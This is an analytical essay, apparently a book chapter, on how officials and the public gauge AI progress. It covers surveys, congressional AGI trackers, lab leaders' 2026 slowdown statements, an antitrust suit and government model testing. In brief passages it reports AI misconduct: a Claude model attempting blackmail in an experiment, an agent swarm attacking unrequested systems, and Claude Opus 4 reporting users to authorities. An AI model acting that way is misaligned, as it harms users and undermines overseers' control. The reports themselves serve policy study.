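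Of the Swedes surveyed, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people. Taken literally, these answers mean that some respondents expected superintelligent machines but not machines that could match people at every type of job.

Some respondents may have held consistent views, because "all types of jobs" includes nursing and plumbing, and somebody could reasonably think that a machine might outwit every government but still be unable to do either job. Others may have known the idea of uncontrollable machines from films and answered without comparing the two questions. The yes-or-no format also hides degrees of belief, because someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance and someone who thinks it has none will probably both answer no. A minister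 who read only that 28% of Swedes expect human-level AI would get a very different impression from one who read only that 34% expect to lose control of it.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. The optimists, 47% of the sample, expected benefits and few harms. The ambivalent group, 42%, mostly expected uncontrollable superintelligence and mass unemployment, but 81% of them also expected medical breakthroughs. The sceptics, the remaining 11%, expected little benefit or harm. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were much more likely to be optimists than sceptics, but not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalent. In this sample, then, people who felt informed about AI tended to expect large effects but disagreed about whether those effects would be good.

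Public feeling about AI in the United States has barely changed in the past year. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The two-point difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error is 1.8 points. The measured abilities of AI rose quickly in the same period, so feelings about AI appear to be a poor guide to what people know about its progress.

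Americans also seem to have different worries from the people who brief officials on loss of control. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and found that they worried far more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. In a separate YouGov poll in June 2025, 43% said they were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But when Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, only about 1% mention AI. A member of Congress who hears mainly from constituents with complaints will hear much more about prices and health care than about superintelligence.

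### Counting what members of Congress say

In early 2026, an independent researcher used AI to review what every member of Congress had said publicly about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human survival, and how much they focused on competition with China. The review cost a few hundred dollars.

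The researcher concluded that roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The parties did not clearly differ on this, though the members most worried about human survival were mostly Democrats. The search found no substantial quotation about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total.

Those 151 are not necessarily sceptics. Some probably have no opinion, and others may have one but see no advantage in stating it, like the ten legislators who each waited for the others. The model may also have missed remarks members made on local radio or at a town hall.

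The 20 are a mixed group too. Representative Brad Sherman compared humanity's position with that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived. About a third of the group, including Senator Pete Ricketts, seemed to worry mainly or only about losing a race with China. Representative Eric Burlison said AI would probably rank among the century's most important technological changes, which Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world over decades, could also accept. The researcher checked the quotations and found very few errors, but acknowledged that the scores were noisy.

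The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington, keeps a second count, of current members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI. In mid-2026 the total was 40, or about 7% of members.

The tracker's total is twice as high partly because its criterion is looser. A member can discuss AGI without believing it is near, or mention it to dismiss it. The two counts were also taken several months apart. If the number of members who discuss AGI doubles every 5.5 months, as people who cited the tracker in mid-2026 reported, growth alone could account for most of the difference. The totals aren't enough to separate the effect of growth from that of the definition.

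The head of CeSIA counted roughly three members of Congress who had proposed laws about these risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require developers to test frontier systems for loss of control before release, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a separate bill. The number of members engaged with advanced AI in 2026 is therefore about 40 if an observer counts mentions, about 20 if they count apparent conviction, and about three if they count legislation.

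### From 40 members to half of Congress

It is tempting to extend the tracker's trend. Half of Congress is 268 members. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the wait from mid-2026 would be

5.5 × log₂(268 / 40) = 5.5 × 2.74 ≈ 15 months

On this calculation, half of Congress will have discussed AGI or loss of control by autumn 2027.

The tracker's history is a strong reason to doubt this. The count was only a handful in early 2023, about 40 months before it reached 40. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, so the average doubling time was about 13 months. If the count had doubled every 5.5 months throughout, five members would have become more than 700, in a Congress of 535. The 5.5-month figure presumably describes a shorter period of faster growth. With a doubling time of 13 months, the count would reach half of Congress in about three years.

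Congress also has a fixed number of seats, whereas METR's time horizon has no obvious upper limit. If the number of members who have mentioned AGI kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would include all of Congress within 21 months, but growth would slow well before that, at a level nobody can predict. If only 200 members ever see a reason to mention AGI, the count will never reach half of Congress.

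The members who speak first are probably the easiest to interest. The list of 20 includes Representative Bill Foster, who applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, and Representative Don Beyer, who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Few of their colleagues have a similar background. But each member who speaks makes it a little safer for the next, so the count could also jump suddenly, as it did in the version of the ten-legislator example where one speech led everyone else to speak. Elections make the count harder to predict, because the tracker drops members who leave office.

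Reaching half would mean less than it sounds, because a member only has to discuss AGI to qualify. The 268 members could include many who had mentioned it once, in answer to a reporter, and had no plan to act on it.

### Submissions to the United Nations

The same problem of definition affects a count of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, a consultation on how to govern AI. CeSIA searched them for exact words and phrases and reported that fewer than 1% raised threats to human existence.

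A commenter then pointed out that about 7% of the submissions, or a little over 100, raised concerns about loss of control. CeSIA read those that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals and found that only about ten described human extinction, the disempowerment of humanity or an uncontrollable superintelligence. It therefore kept the figure of under 1% for explicitly existential concerns and accepted 7% for broader concerns about loss of control. More than 200 submissions, about 13%, called for "red lines", or limits that AI developers or users must not cross.

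An advocate could quote the 13% to argue that demand for strict limits is widespread, or the figure of under 1% to argue that hardly anyone is discussing the real danger, and either number would be correct. Searching for exact phrases also produces predictable errors. It misses a submission that warns of machines "nobody can switch off" unless someone thought to search for those words, and it can count a submission that mentions extinction only to call the idea a distraction.

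CeSIA's head suspects that many organisations censor themselves, and had seen about ten do so in a joint document. Self-censorship could explain part of the low figure. But many groups that answer a UN consultation work on other subjects, such as children's safety or access to technology in poorer countries, and may not share the concern. Readers can't tell from the count which groups censored themselves and which weren't concerned. The count also gives every submission equal weight, so it is weak evidence of the beliefs of the ministers and diplomats who will decide what the UN does.

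### What lawmakers ask

Hearings are more informative than counts, because members have to choose how to use a few minutes with an expert. In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the hearing as showing a level of situational awareness "unthinkable just months ago".

Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of AI that does its own research and development. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its developers. Seth Moulton proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, and Raja Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have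 to deal with. But this was the last of her questions, and she left no time for an answer. Most of the hearing dealt with China, including chip smuggling, exports and which country's technology the rest of the world would use.

Tokuda began by telling one witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. This is better evidence that she had heard the argument than that she already believed it. By April 2026, Beall was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, which keeps the tracker. An advocacy group that helps inform lawmakers also has an interest in reporting that more of them are paying attention, which is another reason to examine the statements it counts.

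A single hearing can noticeably affect such counts. In the early 2026 project, the quotations from Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both came from this hearing, and the researcher noted that Tokuda's rating was based on very few public statements. Representative Dusty Johnson said at the same hearing that anyone who felt no urgency about AI was not paying attention, but he is not on the list of 20. Members whose committees never hold a hearing on AGI have fewer chances to be quoted on it, regardless of their views.

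Ten months later, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Its members asked about a much wider range of subjects, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story posted on Representative Dave Min's website. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography. John McGuire feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let the US military use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari raised AI's use in the war with Iran and its demand for energy.

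Eli Crane asked the panel whether the race to build AI might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he said the government should seriously fund safety research. Burlison was one of the 20 members the project had classed as taking AGI seriously. He compared a company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

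Most of these questions make sense whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. Deepfake pornography was already a problem, so a member could ask about it without having an opinion on AGI. The speed of progress came up mainly as a worry about Congress. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible rules in place, and imagined looking back in ten years to find "the house is on fire". That view is consistent with expecting AGI in five years or in 25.

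The tracker's count of AGI mentions was rising between June 2025 and April 2026, although these two events alone might suggest that Congress had lost interest in AGI. The events had different members, witnesses and purposes. A committee on China had reason to ask who would reach superintelligence first, while an oversight subcommittee had reason to ask about federal workers' chatbots. Detecting a trend would require following the same committee, or preferably the same people, for several years.

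### Ted Lieu's changing concern

Following one lawmaker over time can show how their views change. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI and called for regulation to prevent several alarming scenarios. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and told Politico he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced systems. He said that perhaps people should be scared, but that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop before legislating.

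His concern seems to have returned later. In July 2025 he said the world was entering the era of AI agents, and the early 2026 project placed him among the members who took both AGI and its dangers seriously.

Politico connected the cooling in 2024 to a lobbying campaign by companies including IBM and Meta, which argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, said that year that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer pictured "an army of evil robots". Lobbying may well have contributed, but Lieu's own explanation was different, and reasonable. A person can still worry about a technology but decide that nobody has yet described the danger precisely enough to write a law against it. Lieu's support for legislation may have fallen in 2024 more than his estimate of the risk.

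A tracker that adds members when they first voice concern and removes them only when they leave office would miss all of this. It would have added Lieu in 2023 and kept him on the list throughout 2024, when he was telling reporters that he saw no case for a crackdown. If several members became less concerned while new ones spoke up, the total would keep rising even if the number currently worried stayed the same.

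## What lab leaders and governments say, and how far to believe it

AI company leaders see new models months before legislators do, and they talk about AI far more often. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival companies publicly agreed that their industry should slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Three other lab leaders responded within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more guarded, calling the direction correct but saying the details needed work.

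Many employees had already taken a similar position. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet call for a slowdown. Six days before Amodei's essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common, because he thought no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

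### What Amodei proposed

Amodei had argued almost the opposite in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped.

In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

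His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. Suppose that lead is eight months, and they halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. After 16 months the lead will be gone, and they will have made eight months' worth of progress at the old rate, which gives them eight extra months for safety research. A gentler slowdown would use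 up the lead more slowly but gain no more time. So the extra time Amodei wants depends on China slowing down too, unless the lead is longer than a year.

The other leaders endorsed much less than this plan. None of the three replies named a speed or a date, and Amodei wrote that pacing would not halt progress, which would "still seem fast". Almost any release schedule fits that description. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index and scored above the earlier trend. Anthropic had probably begun work on the model before September, so the release is poor evidence that Amodei was insincere. But an official who took the September statements as a forecast of slower progress that autumn would have been wrong.

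By November, Amodei wanted legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

### Where company leaders disagree

Company leaders mostly agree that progress is fast, and several have made automated AI research an explicit goal. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei thinks companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", but he also says it is starting to happen at Anthropic.

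Lab leaders' dates are hard to compare because they refer to different milestones. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. Soon afterwards Fortune reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge progress by whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year. Suleyman and Nadella could both be right, since AI might become able to do most office work years before it had that effect on growth.

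Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang argued that developers make AI safer by working in the open, as medical researchers do. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company that would have to slow down, so Huang is no more impartial about AI's risks than Amodei is.

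The leaders who want a slowdown also differ about who should start it. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitments. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for legislation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, opposed a slowdown because it would let China catch up, but dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules that govern them.

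### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They are asking for three times their losses and an order for the companies to stop.

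*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for some weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

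The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. US courts usually judge such agreements by their effects on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The companies would probably do better to argue that they never made an agreement. A company is allowed to slow down on its own, even if it expects its rivals to do the same, and saying "Dario is right" is very different from promising to delay a product.

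This makes it harder for AI companies to build common knowledge about pace. Companies could each promise to wait at some level of capability if the others wait too, like the legislators who signed an open letter on condition that four others did. But an exchange of conditional promises between competitors is very close to what antitrust law means by an agreement. Publishing figures about one's own models, as Pachocki and Kaplan did in November, is safer than agreeing with competitors on what to do about them. The suit also gives company lawyers a reason to make executives' future statements vaguer, which would make them less useful as evidence.

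An antitrust exemption would remove much of this risk, and some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted protection from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

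Antitrust specialists also mostly oppose a formal exemption for companies that coordinate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them whether such companies need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most who answered opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, though at least one would have accepted an exemption. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

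If they are right, companies can probably compare test methods, report incidents to each other and set technical standards without a new law. Agreeing on how fast to improve their products is much riskier. Speed limits set by law, such as those Amodei proposed in November, would largely avoid this risk because companies would not need a deal with their rivals.

### What the Biden White House believed

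Governments say less about the pace of AI than companies do, and some of the clearest statements come from people who have left office. Ben Buchanan was the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. On Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025, he said he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He disliked the term "AGI" but thought it would fit those systems.

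Buchanan was one adviser making a forecast, so the New York Times overstated the case when it called the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, but because he worked on AI full time, he may have taken it more seriously than the rest of the administration did. He also pointed out that the Defense Department had not funded this technology as it had many earlier ones, so officials had less early insight into it.

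The administration's actions are a useful check on what Buchanan said in the interview. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and tightened the rules several times. This would be consistent with officials believing that AI would soon be very powerful, or with their mainly worrying about ordinary military uses of computing. A belief in AGI by 2028 should also have produced urgent plans for the effect on jobs, but Buchanan had no detailed plan to describe when Klein pressed him on it.

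Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, reported that AGI was an awkward subject in global policy circles around the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Amodei addressed the summit only weeks after writing that powerful AI could be two years away, so the delegates had a chance to hear the argument. Ball's report is one person's impression, and the awkwardness has at least two explanations, which would be hard to tell apart from the outside. Some officials may have thought AGI was fantasy and felt embarrassed for people who raised it. Others may have taken it seriously but feared looking foolish, or thought the subject useless to a country with no frontier company.

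### Trump on "Super Intelligence"

President Trump's words and actions on AI safety in September 2026 are hard to reconcile. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating concerns about AI, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel), and called the concerns a "hoax", according to *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (TechSpot). Then, on 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

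Observers disagreed about what the voluntary accord meant, though their readings can both be true. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei wrote in November that the accord supported steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

By early October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

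It is hard to tell whether Trump is coming round to the view that superintelligence is dangerous, as the remark suggests. On the day of the accord, he also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so he may have been talking about chatbots, military software or AI in general. The order will also complicate counts like those of members of Congress, because a federal document that mentions "super intelligence" may now be referring to any kind of AI.

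Trump may have changed his mind between September and November. He may also have wanted to announce an agreement after a summit, much as he had wanted to reassure voters before the midterm elections. His words fit either explanation, so detailed rules on guardrails, or money to enforce them, would be better evidence that he had become more concerned.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Four days before Trump's remarks, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance. The essay warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

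Chinese officials had sounded quite different in September. After the alarm in Silicon Valley, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) said Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart.

Sheehan claims that the language is unusual for such an outlet, which doesn't mean that Chinese policy has changed. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view. The essay does not call for slowing down, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Chinese companies continue to pursue automated research. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence.

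The essay may matter more because it makes it safer for others to voice the same concern than because of what it reveals about Xi's beliefs. Now that the Party's journal has printed a warning about human survival, Chinese officials and scientists can repeat it at less risk, and their colleagues know this. More such statements over the next year would suggest that the concern was already common in private, though some people would presumably just be following the journal.

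### Are the warnings self-interested?

Many people discount what AI companies say about danger because the companies profit from being believed. Some see the warnings as advertising, since a product that could take over the internet must be very powerful, and others see them as a way to get favourable rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse".

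If the warnings are advertising, it is hard to explain why companies would risk the consequences. The September warnings brought a lawsuit within a week, and they could help Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Rules that favour the labs are a more serious worry, partly because lab leaders can propose them without lying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. Because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf thinks Amodei's concern came second to commercial ambition. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, similarly advised readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become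 cover for entrenching American labs.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fraction of that would be tempted to apply for one. If the industry paid them equally well, they would depend on the companies they were judging, as Enron's auditors did. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to give them access. Amodei wants governments to require such access for AI evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's objection. But Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's recent assessment illustrate the remaining problem.

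A slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead. If every company had to improve its models at the same limited rate, challengers could not catch up by taking more risks. Such a limit would therefore hold Anthropic back but also protect its position, and nobody outside the company can say which effect is larger.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of the companies reply that scientists with no product to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, have said that AI could threaten human survival, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Many of the AI researchers surveyed that year put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

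This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the concern. It is weaker evidence for their specific claims, because a scientist can worry about extinction without accepting Amodei's 6 to 12 months or wanting an antitrust waiver. Scientists also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated.

Another reply is that some insiders have put their own money at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade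 above 10%. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes both Coxon and Hubinger.

Risking a fortune is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong. The public also hears from an unrepresentative group, because the people who resign in protest are the most worried. Colleagues who saw the same models and were not alarmed had no reason to resign or post about it.

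### Why a public statement is weak evidence of private belief

How much an observer can learn from a statement depends on how often someone who didn't believe it would make it anyway. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a chief executive does or doesn't privately regard AI as a serious danger. Leaders who do would call for a slowdown 80% of the time, and those who don't would do so 40% of the time, for the goodwill or the favourable rules. When the official hears the call, the chance that the leader believes in the danger rises from 50% to

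0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%

Suppose a rival has already made the call and the press is covering it. Staying silent would look reckless, so believers would join in 90% of the time and the rest 70%. Joining in then raises the estimate only to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei, by going first, revealed more about his beliefs than Musk, Altman and Hassabis did. For the same reason, four endorsements in nine hours are much weaker evidence than four made independently.

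Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than statements. If 30% of believers would delay a stock-market listing for safety, but only 5% of other leaders would, a delay raises the estimated chance that a leader is a believer from 50% to 86%. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But companies also postpone listings for ordinary financial reasons, and the more likely it is that OpenAI did so, the weaker the evidence from its delay.

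An official can't assume that leaders exaggerate, either. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. A chief executive may want to sound alarmed to a senator drafting rules but calm to a customer choosing a supplier. Comparing what the same person tells different audiences is therefore more useful than collecting quotations meant for one audience.

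Statements deserve extra weight when the speaker can be penalized if they are false. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and investors can sue over a misleading filing. That statement deserves more weight than Musk's agreement with an essay, which carried no such legal risk.

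## How governments find out for themselves

Officials who don't want to rely on what company leaders tell them need their own evidence, and they tend to get it late. METR's May 2026 review suggested that the best models inside AI companies were at least four months ahead of publicly available ones. Before a model is released, only the developer and those it gives access can test it, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

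The delay matters because dangerous abilities spread. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that once a frontier model can do something, cheaper or openly downloadable models can reliably do it soon afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which usually lets anyone download its models, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. If that is right, an official who learns of a dangerous ability when a company releases a model has three to six months before almost anyone can get it. An official who learned of it when the company did would have seven to ten months. Even that is too short to replace the old software in a country's hospitals, but the earlier warning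 would roughly double the time available to start.

### Situational awareness as a government capacity

Egan and colleagues treat situational awareness as something a government has to build. They use the term to mean the ability to detect new AI capabilities, analyse them and work out what they imply for national security and society. To do this, a government needs information from developers, and it needs officials who can interpret that information. Developers know their models best, but they lack the government's classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, so they can't fully judge some of the dangers.

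The CNAS report pairs awareness with the capacities to change policy quickly and respond to incidents. It says awareness has to come early because many of the best responses to AI risks have little to do with AI. Strengthening power grids against cyberattack and expanding defences against disease both take years, so officials have to start before the threat is obvious.

Egan and colleagues also explain why companies may share less in future. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Critics attacked Anthropic for this, though later tests found that several rival models sometimes did the same. Developers can therefore appear more dangerous than their rivals because they look for problems and report them. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government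 test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the findings might expose it to liability or regulation.

CNAS recommends protecting whistleblowers by law and having the White House science office plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Egan and colleagues don't recommend compulsion now, because they think badly targeted rules could cause the United States to lose its lead. But a government that depends on voluntary disclosure may not notice when companies start to withhold information, so it could easily use the plan too late.

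Negele and colleagues find a more basic gap in Europe, where EU and national institutions have only a limited ability to follow frontier AI. They also list scarce talent, slow adoption by industry, and policies that differ between Brussels and the member states. In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it the following year, so the Commission's expectation had moved by about 25 years within one seven-year budget. Her remark shows that officials can change their minds, but it doesn't show that the Commission had evidence of its own, and "approach human reasoning" is too vague to check.

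People who look at AI only occasionally can also miss steady progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators found it disappointing and some declared that progress had stopped. Negele and colleagues point out that its scores were on trend. The improvement from GPT-4 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released so many models in between that few people noticed. An institution that tested every model would have been much less likely to make this mistake.

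Egan and colleagues blame the weakness partly on European regulation, which they argue drives away the companies whose expertise Europe needs to test AI. However, the EU's AI Office had more than 100 experts by late 2025 and had started with about $54 million, several times what the US government gave its own testing body that year. Europe's difficulty may come more from its officials' distance from the companies that build frontier models than from a lack of officials.

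### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of Britain's AISI. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" in November 2023, and they test models before release only when a developer agrees.

Such an agreement can let a government test a model before the public can use it. In an early joint test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attack. The testers therefore knew more than the public did in October, but a legislator who relied on published findings had to wait for their technical report, which came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

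Cooperation later deepened, though unevenly. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described how the two institutes had found weaknesses in the defences meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving harmful answers. Google's and xAI's documents for their newest models at the time did not mention sharing information with the government.

Egan and colleagues report that AISI was due to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026, while CAISI got between $10 million and $20 million in 2025, with no increase proposed for 2026. They recommended $59.2 million for CAISI. It has a wide range of duties, including testing for weapons risks, examining Chinese models for censorship and helping to write security standards for data centres. In April 2026, Transformer described government evaluations as "broken" in the title of a newsletter that also reported that Chris Fall would be CAISI's next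 director.

Who controls access to a model probably affects what each body publishes about it. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and found them more expensive to use and more vulnerable to some attacks. It could do this without DeepSeek's help because anyone can download the models. If CAISI published an equally critical report on an unreleased American model, the developer might refuse it access to the next one.

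AISI's trends reporting partly avoids this problem. For example, AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks a model can do alone doubles every eight months. That estimate draws on many companies' models, so no single company has much reason to object. A security official can use it to judge how quickly to prepare, but not which model to worry about this month.

Both bodies mostly see models that are finished or nearly finished, so they can judge what a model can do much better than they can judge whether AI is speeding up the research behind the next one. Judging that requires records that companies keep private.

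### What the law makes companies disclose

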